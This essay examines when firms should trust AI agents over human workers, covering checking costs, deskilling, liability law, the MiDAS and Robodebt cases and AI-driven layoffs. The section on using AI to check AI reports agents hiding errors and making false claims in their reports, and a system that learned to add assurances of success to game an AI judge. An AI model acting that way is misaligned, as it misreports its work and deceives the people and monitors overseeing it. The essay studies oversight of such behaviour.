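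The proposal has been tried only with simulated checkers, whose response to pay follows the formula. It is also harder to use in some kinds of work. A firm can put a false figure into a draft report and remove it later, but it can't safely have an agent send a wrong payment to a real customer. Planting copies of past errors may not teach checkers to find new kinds. Most importantly, planted errors give checkers a reason to be attentive, but they don't make the firm bear the losses its agents cause to others. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss still has no reason to pay $5 to check an agent with a 15% error rate, however attentive its staff would be.

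An experiment with real people supports the broader idea that the design of a bonus matters. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) had 180 participants identify distorted images with help from an AI. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus a 3p bonus if they got it without accepting the AI's answer. A third also earned 3p per correct answer, but their bonus was 6p and applied only to images where the AI had low confidence.

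The targeted bonus made people less likely to accept bad advice and improved their results. The bonus that applied to every image led some participants to put the extra money ahead of accuracy. But targeting depends on the AI's confidence being informative, and in Princeton's tests the most accurate agent's confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

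### When the worker decides how much to check

In many jobs, nobody tells an employee how carefully to check an agent's work. The delegation model of Huang and colleagues shows why the employee may check less than the employer wants, even with accurate information about the agent. The worker follows a version of the rule above, checking only if the effort is less than

agent's error rate × share of errors caught × (worker's stake × chance that redoing the task succeeds − effort of redoing it)

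The employer would use the same formula with its own, larger stake. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative figures, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. The employer also counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss. As before, the agent succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%. The table applies their formulas to a task that takes the worker 2.5 units of effort to do personally.

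| Worker's skill at finding errors | Share caught at full effort, which the employer wants | Share caught at the effort the worker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 23% | 0% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% |
| High | 67% | 58% |

The least skilled checkers stop checking, because they would find too few errors to justify the effort. If a task takes even slightly more than the 1.4 units of effort given earlier, a poor checker switches from doing it personally to delegating it without any check.

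This means that a better agent can produce worse results. Suppose a worker who is poor at checking has a task that takes one unit of effort, and succeeds 75% of the time when working alone. If the agent succeeds 65% of the time, the worker would lose 1.4 units from extra failures by delegating, which is more than the effort saved, so the worker does the task. If the agent improves to 70%, the loss falls to 0.7 units and the worker delegates. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer loses about one unit overall.

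Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding workers for checking AI's work, if the employer can observe the checking. That is difficult because an employer can easily record that someone clicked "approve" but not whether they read the work first. Workers' overconfidence in AI makes the problem worse. In Qi and Wang's model, better AI always improves the joint results of people and AI if workers judge it accurately, but can worsen them if workers overrate it and withdraw too much effort.

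### Keeping people able to take over

Checking also depends on skills that people may lose when an agent does most of the work. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that chooses how much of the work to route through people, by having them do it, review it closely or handle difficult cases. They call this share engagement. To keep a worker's skill from declining, engagement must be at least

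h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is how often the AI fails, γ is how quickly unused skill fades and φ is how quickly people learn. When failures are rarer, people get less practice at handling them, so engagement has to be higher. With one set of Singh and colleagues' illustrative values (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), it must be 63% if the AI fails on 35% of tasks, 86% at 10%, and 98% at 1%.

In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) used published evidence to estimate the share at 75% for software development and 92% for radiology. If that meant doing the work by hand, a firm would lose most of its savings from AI. Close review would cost less, but still much more than a glance at a summary. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and has written a book that draws on this research.

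Singh and colleagues find that a firm aims for a lower level of worker skill when it expects the AI to fail rarely, because skilled workers will rarely need to step in. In their numerical example, the AI's output scores 0.5 and the firm wants workers to reach about 0.25. If the AI's expected future failure rate fell from 35% to 30%, that target would fall to about 0.08 by their formula. The example's values are invented, and different values would change the size of the drop but not its direction.

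The need for more engagement depends on Singh and colleagues' assumption that people learn most from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails. If people learned simply by working alongside an AI that functions well, the formula would no longer include the failure rate, and the required share would not change as the AI improved. Practice on simulated failures might have a similar effect.

Some evidence suggests that skills fade when people use AI. The best-known study found that experienced doctors detected growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, but in 22.4% of those they later did without it. Bauer notes that other researchers dispute whether the AI caused the decline, and that the study has since been corrected. Singh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which programmers who used AI to learn a new set of software tools became worse at reading and debugging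 code unaided. About half of business leaders surveyed by Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI, said they already saw staff losing skills.

Workers may resist losing their skills more than their employers do. Those skills are valuable in other jobs, so a firm that lets them fade may struggle to recruit. In Singh and colleagues' model, competition for staff can lead firms to invest more in skill than the need for a fallback would justify, particularly for their best workers. Competition can also lead firms to invest less, because a trained worker may leave. In a downturn with few vacancies, workers would find it harder to leave, so firms would have one less reason to keep them in practice.

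### Using AI to check AI

If people are expensive, inattentive and losing practice, a firm may prefer to have another AI system do the checking. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector is one of the few such systems with measured results. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in coding agents' reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A firm that buys a powerful model and gives it a one-line instruction may therefore get much weaker oversight than it expects.

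The difference greatly affects the cost comparison. In an earlier example, an agent hid 80% of its errors, and checkers caught 95% of the errors it admitted but only 45% of those it hid. Suppose every hidden error comes with a false claim, and checkers treat a flagged claim as if the agent had admitted the error.

| Help for the human checker | Share of errors caught | Highest acceptable error rate |
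|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 18% |
| The same model with a simple request | 79% | 31% |
| FaithDetector | 90% | 47% |

This is a best case, because it leaves out the cost of running the detector and investigating false alarms. FaithDetector also checks only whether a report matches the record, so it would not flag a bad decision that an agent describes honestly. It is sometimes too strict as well. When an agent said that installing some software had created a file, the detector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed the file was there, although the installation would normally create it.

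A second checker helps most when it misses different errors from the first. Suppose a person and an AI system each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4%. If the AI misses everything the person misses, they still miss 20%. In the running example, the highest acceptable error rate would be 66% in the first case and 32% in the second, before counting the cost of the AI checker.

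Two AI systems may be especially likely to make the same mistakes if they come from the same developer or learned from similar data. The way an agent writes can also mislead a checker. Yang and colleagues cite research in which confident closing statements influenced AI judges. They also cite a case in which an AI system that simulated software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate.

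A firm can test whether its AI and human checkers miss the same errors by planting errors for both and counting how many get past both. Until it does, it can't assume that multiplying their separate miss rates gives the true combined rate.

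## Who pays when an automated decision is wrong

The running example assumed, for illustration, that the firm bears a quarter of each loss. A real firm's share depends on what the law requires it to pay, whether it has the money, and how many of the people it harms make a claim.

### How liability changes the firm's own threshold

Courts mostly apply one of two rules when someone causes harm. Under strict liability, the injurer pays however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, compares the two in a model where the best level of care minimises

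x + p(x)L

Here x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. At the best level of care, the last dollar spent prevents exactly a dollar of expected loss.

Under either strict liability or negligence, an injurer that cares only about its average costs, and can always pay, chooses the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents. Under strict liability, it pays both costs itself. Under negligence, the court requires that level of care, and meeting the standard costs less than paying for accidents. But an injurer that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may take up an activity that does more harm than good.

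That difference is large for an AI agent. Suppose a court accepts that the firm takes proper care if it runs the $5 check and redoes whatever the check catches. Suppose also that the firm owes nothing for a careful employee's mistakes. The agent then costs the firm $6 per task plus an average of $16 per error, while the person costs $20.

| What the firm pays for | Highest error rate it will accept |
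|---|---|
| Every missed error (strict liability) | 32% |
| A quarter of the loss from missed errors | 58% |
| No missed errors, because it checks (negligence) | 88% |

Negligence law gives this firm a good reason to check the agent but little reason not to use it. The firm would have more reason to avoid a very unreliable agent if courts treated choosing one as careless in itself.

Either rule works less well if whoever caused the harm can't pay for all of it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the liability as only $30,000. Suppose one missed error in 100,000 causes an extra $10 million of damage. That adds $100 to the average loss from a missed error and lowers the acceptable error rate to 26% if all losses are counted. A firm with only $1 million to lose counts just $10 of that $100, so it will accept an error rate of 31%.

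Shavell proves that an injurer with very few assets takes no care under strict liability, and that care rises as assets grow. A negligence rule preserves more of the incentive to take care, because a small increase in care can remove the whole liability. The two rules differ in the same way when a firm has the money but pays only a quarter of its victims' losses. Such a firm saved $1.40 per task in the earlier calculation by not checking an agent with a 15% error rate, but that calculation was based on strict liability. Under negligence, skipping the check would cost the firm 10 cents more per task than checking.

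If courts award only the loss itself, a firm that is rarely sued will take too little care, however rich it is. Courts could correct for this by raising damages. If one victim in four sues, damages of four times the loss would restore the firm's incentive to take care.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the Great Recession had pushed unemployment in the state to 15.3% and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion by 2010. State auditors had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

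Charette explains in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the state's unemployment agency wanted MiDAS to pay benefits more accurately, handle claims faster and cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency laid off 400 people the year before MiDAS began.

MiDAS followed fixed rules. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. One woman who hadn't replied received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

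These details come from *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The agency's consultants had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, but the agency let MiDAS issue findings by itself, usually at night. The consultants had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

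Michigan later reviewed its fraud findings against claimants who had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

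The often-quoted 93% comes from an earlier, partial review that reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). All these rates are shares of accusations, not of every claim MiDAS processed, so they can't be compared with the error rates in the running example. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

Investigators did better than the software, though the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. They could also be applying the same rules as the software. In a batch of reversals that had involved staff, 72% of the original findings relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaging could make it look as if people had worked in weeks when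 they hadn't, and a reviewer who used the same averages would repeat the error.

There is some dispute about what the agency's leaders knew. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had run the agency and later led its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found the record unclear on which director he had told. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, testified that she knew of no serious problems. She had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. When the US Department of Labor warned her in September that software could not make such findings, she disputed the department's reading of the rules.

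While MiDAS ran, its mistakes brought in money. According to Charette, the agency's funds rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. Unlike the firm in the running example, which always loses something when it misses an error, the agency could gain from a false accusation that nobody contested. Checking such an accusation would have meant paying for an examiner's time and giving up the penalty. The size of the gain from false accusations is uncertain, because some of the money came from real fraud and the agency never collected many of the penalties.

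Carr reports that claimants lost homes, went bankrupt and failed credit checks for years. In 2017 the state began refunding $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people MiDAS had wrongly accused. According to Legal News, Michigan's Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reports that the judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering everything, or more, for the people they could still represent.

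Claimants gained less from a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The trial court refused to let it proceed as a class action. The appeals court then ruled that two supervisors were immune, because the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took their money, and no clearly established law required more.

The refunds and the settlement come to about $41 million. Assuming each of the 400 staff cost $60,000 a year, the agency would have saved that much in wages in under two years. This comparison leaves out legal fees and the $44.4 million the system cost, but also the penalties the state kept. The state may not have lost money on MiDAS, even though most of its automated accusations were wrong.

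### Australia's averaged debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a much larger scale, and cost the government far more. It began in the 2015–16 budget, as part of a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of that was to come from recovering overpaid benefits, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). Australia wasn't in recession, but ministers wanted savings. The head of the later public inquiry, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), criticised how far officials would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

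The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the system would wrongly count A$1,000 of unreported income for each fortnight on benefits. The error was most likely for people with irregular work, and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year, as an expert report to the inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy.

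The government shifted the work of checking its inferences onto the people it accused. Those who received a notice had to prove that the inference was wrong, sometimes with records from years earlier. If they couldn't, the government demanded the money.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out what officials knew.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Internal advice warns that averaging may not comply with social security law |
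| March 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves a proposal that mentions neither averaging nor the legal problem |
| January 2017 | The government pauses the scheme after public criticism |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, an official watchdog, concludes that the scheme is lawful, and it resumes |
| September 2019 | The government's senior legal adviser says that parts of the averaging process break the law |

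The Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It called both acts serious corrupt conduct but lacked enough admissible evidence for a prosecution. It cleared four other people. Tribunals had ruled against averaging in individual cases while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

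The inquiry found the results "frequently inaccurate", but there is no overall error rate comparable to Michigan's. According to an early figure cited by Charette, more than 20% of letters were sent in error or greatly overstated the debt. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Robodebt had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion by June 2026, when a court approved the latest settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is at least A$700 million more than the whole package was meant to save. Australia had the money to pay, so the scheme isn't explained by Shavell's problem of parties being unable to pay for the harm they cause. The government counted the savings immediately in its 2015 budget, but the costs came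 too late to influence its decision, with the latest settlement approved eleven years later.

### What carries over to AI agents

MiDAS and Robodebt were simple rule-based systems, not AI agents, so their error rates don't show how often an agent would fail. Their errors also came from faulty rules that officials chose, whereas an agent can break a sound rule without anyone deciding that it should.

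Government agencies also differ from firms because people can't take an unemployment claim to a competitor, and agencies can seize tax refunds. Competition and customer complaints should therefore restrain most firms more than they restrained these agencies, though the difference should be smaller where customers are locked into a contract.

The way accused people respond is more likely to be the same with AI agents. By the time of Michigan's review, appeals had settled 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total. Nobody had appealed the other 62,784, most of which the state later reversed. Some people never saw the notice, and others missed the deadline. Someone who receives a confidently worded but mistaken decision from an agent may also assume it is correct.

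Mistakes caused by a fixed rule are easier to trace. Once Australia accepted that income averaging was unlawful, it could cancel every debt that relied on it. If an agent makes different mistakes in similar cases, no single rule identifies the affected decisions, so a firm might have to reopen each one. If the firm kept poor records, neither it nor its customers could establish who was owed money.

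MiDAS also fits the prediction that an organisation under financial strain will accept less reliable automation and remove the people who check it. But it is only one case, and Robodebt shows that pressure to save money can have the same result without a recession.

### When few people appeal

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in November 2023, make a similar complaint about a private firm, the American insurer UnitedHealth. The case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used those estimates to cut off payment for elderly patients' care against their doctors' advice. They also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed.

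UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it helps staff plan care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

Even if the 90% figure is right, it could overstate the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate affects the insurer's incentives more. At the alleged rates, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals and about two reversals. Even if only 100 of those refusals were wrong, the insurer would avoid paying for about 98 of them.

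In the running example, a firm that bears less than about 9.7% of each loss would save money by using an unchecked agent that got every task wrong. No real firm could do that for long, because its customers would leave. But when a firm faces very few claims, its incentive to avoid errors depends almost entirely on customers noticing bad work.

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes now

Courts have shown little sympathy for firms that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

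That negligence ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, but the principle should apply at least as strongly to an agent that takes the action itself. Few people will spend weeks pursuing C$650, though, so the ruling raises the share of claims that succeed more than the number of claims people make.

The European Union is moving towards strict liability for some of the harm caused by automated decisions. A revised directive, due to cover products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers pay for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data caused by defects. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a refund that an agent wrongly refuses, though these make up much of the harm an office agent is likely to do.

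Developers and their customers also divide the losses by contract. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that a firm can hand a task to someone else's agent more easily than it can hand over responsibility for the result. They expect firms to keep control of work such as audit approval, where checking is expensive and someone must be accountable for the outcome. Their theory suggests that liability will limit the use of agents most in professions that already require a named person to sign.

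Software suppliers commonly limit what they owe a customer to about a year's fees. In the running example, an agent with a 40% error rate causes $16 of undetected losses per task and costs $1 to run. Even if the developer receives that whole dollar, this limit covers at most about a sixteenth of the year's losses. The firm using the agent has to bear the rest or leave it with the victims.

Such a clause doesn't by itself widen the gap between the firm's own threshold and the full-cost threshold. If the firm using the agent pays its victims in full, it will count every loss when it decides whether to use the agent. The clause does more harm when the firm is small, because victims may then have nobody to sue who can pay. They can sometimes sue the supplier directly. In the MiDAS litigation, the district court refused to dismiss the claims against the software company and the consultants, even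 though the agency had written the fraud rules.

Insurance could make up for a firm's lack of money, but Shavell explains why such a firm may not want it. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. An insurer that can observe precautions will charge careless customers more, which gives them reason to take proper care. Otherwise, insurance may make customers less careful, since it pays for part of the damage however careful they are.

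Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. An exclusion gives a wealthy firm more reason to be careful, because it must now pay for the agent's mistakes itself. A firm with few assets may carry on uninsured, leaving its victims worse off. Shavell (2005) examines one remedy, requiring a minimum level of assets from anyone who wants to take part in a risky activity.

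Specialised cover is closer to what is optimal in Shavell's model. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies in 2025 that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The assessment gives the insurer some information about reliability before it sets a price. But the policy wouldn't pay for an agent that was poor from the start and stayed that way.

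These measures come closest to closing the gap when losses are large and easy to trace and the victim is a business with a contract and a lawyer. An agent that sends a supplier's payment to the wrong account will probably cost its owner nearly the full amount. The gap will probably stay wide for the many small financial losses that people don't notice or can't prove. Class actions can combine such claims, but Michigan's took almost nine years and paid about one in thirteen of the people wrongly accused. Nobody has measured what share of the losses agents cause is paid by firms, so the quarter in the running example could be too high for consumer refunds and too low for business payments.

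## What firms under cost pressure have done with AI so far

Many firms have cut staff before knowing what AI could do for them, and some have since reversed course. In the best-known reversals, the mistake hurt the firm itself, and the firm could see the harm. There is much less evidence on what firms do when other people bear the losses.

### Job cuts made ahead of results

In late 2025, several groups asked about AI and jobs and got very different answers. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, surveyed executives worldwide. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed large firms that were using or testing automation. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed US finance chiefs. According to Fortune (2025), Goldman Sachs asked its bankers what their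 clients were doing.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Srinivasan | 1,006 executives, December 2025 | 39% had made low-to-moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people |
| Gartner | 350 executives at firms with revenue of at least $1 billion, third quarter of 2025 | About 80% had reduced their workforce |
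| Baslandze and colleagues | 748 finance executives, November 2025 to January 2026 | 44% described roles that AI had replaced or would replace, 50% said there were none, and 6% were unsure |
| Goldman Sachs | Its bankers, October 2025 | 11% of clients were cutting jobs because of AI, or 31% in technology, media and communications |

The most direct evidence that firms make cuts in anticipation of AI is Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, quoted in *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, in which 60% had already done so. In HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, the two researchers advise employers not to base staffing decisions on abilities that AI hasn't yet shown.

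Gartner's 80% is higher partly because every firm in the sample had at least started a pilot. Its definition of automation was also much broader than AI agents and included older software that follows fixed rules. A firm that shrank after automating may have done so for other reasons.

The cuts may also be small. According to CIO (2026), the average reduction in Gartner's survey was between 1% and 15%. The finance chiefs who described some replacement of roles expected AI to reduce their firms' total employment by 0.55% in 2026, which is five or six jobs in a firm of 1,000. Larger firms expected bigger reductions and were more likely to say they had invested in AI to save on labour. But half of the firms in the finance chiefs' survey had fewer than 120 employees, so it mostly covers businesses without whole departments to automate.

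More than 40% of these smaller firms hadn't invested in AI at all in 2025. The most common reason, given by 42%, was that they considered the technology too immature. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this caution, though the question covered all kinds of AI, not just agents.

### Cuts and returns

Gartner found that firms reporting high returns from automation had cut staff at nearly the same rate as firms reporting modest or negative returns. If AI could do the work of the people who left, firms that cut staff should be getting better returns than firms that didn't.

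This doesn't prove that the cuts were mistakes. The executives judged their own returns, some cuts were probably too recent to have paid off, and Gartner compared how many firms had cut, not how deeply. Firms with high returns may also have earned them in other ways. Baslandze and colleagues found that gains in revenue per worker went mainly to firms that had invested in AI to improve products or reach customers. Firms that wanted to reduce labour costs saw no clear gain, although the researchers think such savings may take longer to appear.

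Layoffs may reduce a firm's return on AI. In a 2026 Fortune commentary, researchers who analysed millions of employee reviews argue that AI-related layoffs make the remaining staff more negative about AI, and that staff attitudes are among the strongest predictors of whether AI makes a firm more productive. People who expect an agent to take their job have little reason to help correct it. In the cost comparison, that would lower the share of errors that checking catches.

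Executives may also overestimate what AI has done for them. Baslandze and colleagues asked finance chiefs how much AI had raised productivity, and separately how it had changed revenue and employment. Firms that invested in AI gained 2.4 percentage points more productivity in 2025 than firms that didn't, according to the executives' direct estimates, but only 1.0 point more when the gain is calculated from the changes they reported in revenue and employment. They attribute most of the difference to revenue that hasn't arrived yet and to quality improvements that revenue doesn't capture. If the executives are instead too optimistic, firms will keep agents that don't pay for themselves.

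### Whether AI was the real reason

A firm cutting staff because of weak sales has a reason to blame the cuts on AI, since that makes it look modern instead of troubled. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* raises this possibility. It also cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount to some extent within two years, but only 32% of executives thought their organisation combined people and AI effectively.

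The gap between the surveys supports the objection. Finance chiefs answering a research survey have less reason to impress investors than a chief executive announcing layoffs. They attributed almost no net job losses to AI in 2025 and expected a decline of about 0.4% in jobs across the economy in 2026. Goldman's bankers reported that few clients were cutting jobs because of AI, and only a fifth of the bankers said their clients used AI mostly to cut costs. Motives can also be hard to separate. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* cites a December survey in which two thirds of chief executives blamed hiring freezes on uncertainty about both the economy and AI.

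If AI was only an excuse for the job cuts, the cuts are not evidence that firms gave work to unreliable agents. The remaining staff may have taken over the work, or it may have stopped. But a cut made for other reasons can still lead a firm to accept a worse agent later, because having people do the work becomes more expensive. Suppose the remaining staff can do a task only on overtime, at $30 instead of $20. The highest acceptable error rate in the running example then rises from 32% to 44%, even if the firm counts every loss.

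Surveys of layoffs can't settle the question by themselves. Individual cases are needed to show which work a firm handed to AI and what went wrong.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, was under heavy pressure to cut costs. In 2022 investors reduced its valuation from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion, and it laid off about a tenth of its staff. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and would add $40 million to profit that year.

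Klarna's assistant could handle refunds and returns as well as answer questions, so it is the closest to an agent of the three cases here. Early on, Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff and came back with the same problem 25% less often.

At the first month's pace, a $40 million profit is about $1.45 per conversation. The whole gain would disappear if one conversation in a hundred went badly enough to lose Klarna $145 of business. Failures that rare could easily not show up in average satisfaction scores.

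In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote customer service workers so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept its AI assistant, and by November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million.

Klarna reversed its policy on human staff but kept the AI. It never published an error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the assistant was too unreliable for the job or only unsuitable for some customers. The best explanation is that Klarna underestimated how much poor service would cost it. Siemiatkowski also had a personal reason to show savings quickly, because Klarna was preparing to sell shares in New York. But he was a large shareholder and also stood to lose from poor service, so the case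 is weak evidence that a manager acted against the firm's interest.

### Forty-five jobs at an Australian bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

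The bank backed down in August. It said its assessment had overlooked relevant business considerations and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the affected staff choose whether to keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

The voice system handled simple calls and seems closer to a chatbot than to an agent. The bank's known mistake was overestimating how much work the system had removed, which it could have done even if every answer was correct. The bank itself bore much of the harm, through overtime and longer queues.

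The bank had just made an annual profit of more than A$10 billion. If each job cost A$100,000 a year, the cuts would have saved A$4.5 million a year, less than 0.05% of that profit. Large firms evidently pursue small savings from automation even when they aren't in financial trouble.

### Ford's experienced engineers

*Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford added the 350 engineers over three years, from former employees and people who had worked for its suppliers. Ford said they came through "internal promotions or new talent", according to a statement reproduced in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz), so some had never left. The case is often simplified to a story of Ford firing engineers, replacing them with AI and hiring them back.

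Charles Poon, who runs Ford's vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly believed that giving its design requirements to AI would be enough to produce a good car. According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), experienced staff had left before anyone built their knowledge into the systems, which then amplified poor information instead of catching faults. Poon was vague about why they left. Ford has shed roughly 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but nobody has shown how many of those it cut because it expected AI to do the work.

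The technology Ford relied on was mostly automation that predates AI agents. In *Ford Values Human Expertise Over Machines*, Solis quotes the chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, as saying that Ford had relied increasingly on "automated quality systems". Cameras that inspect hoses and tools that check designs aren't agents. The hiring also began around 2023, before firms were using agents widely.

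Ford noticed the quality problem through recalls, which were costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. The new engineers now review designs every week, train junior staff and correct the AI tools. Ford added a 40-person team for software quality but kept its inspection cameras, which make millions of checks across 33 plants. In June 2026 it ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of problems that owners report in the first 90 days of ownership, up from tenth a year earlier.

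Ford's new cars are improving, but its recalls have not yet fallen. By late June, Ford had issued 51 in 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than double the number from any other manufacturer. A recall can involve a car designed years ago, so Ford is still fixing old mistakes. Galhotra expects recalls to fall but wouldn't say when.

Like the other two cases, this was a misjudgment, and the delay between a design and its failure made it worse. Drivers also bore part of the loss, through risk and inconvenience, but recalls shifted enough of it back to Ford to force a change.

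### How common reversals are

Surveys suggest that other firms have had similar regrets. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 32% of US managers have rehired for a role they had cut because of AI. In a Careerminds survey, 54.6% of respondents said AI had needed more oversight than expected, and in a Sinch survey, 74% said they had rolled back agents. Careerminds sells support services for laid-off staff, and Sinch sells customer communication software, so both benefit if employers think replacing people with AI is harder than it looks.

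These are percentages of managers or firms, not of jobs or agents, so a manager who cut 20 roles and refilled one is counted in the 32%. A rollback could mean abandoning an agent or returning to an earlier version while someone fixes a fault. A careful firm might often return to an earlier version.

The Careerminds figure is the most relevant to the cost comparison, because unexpected oversight makes an agent more expensive even if the firm predicted its error rate correctly. In the running example, if checking costs $10 instead of the expected $5, the highest acceptable error rate falls from 32% to 23%. A firm that adopted an agent with a 30% error rate, expecting to save a little over $1 a task, would instead lose nearly $4 a task.

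Hoque, Davenport and Scade write in *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* that early layoffs often did not bring the expected returns and created new demands for human oversight. They recommend that firms divide jobs into tasks and find out which tasks AI does well before setting a target for cuts. IBM may be an example of that approach. Illingworth reports that IBM's human-resources agent answers 94% of staff queries and that the company is tripling its hiring of graduates. The graduates are being hired for other work, so this is not evidence that the agent failed.

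Every reversal shows that a firm could correct itself, and that its first decision was wrong or at least premature. But reversals don't show how many bad decisions firms never correct. A third of managers rehiring would be reassuring if only a third had made a mistake, but alarming if nearly all had.

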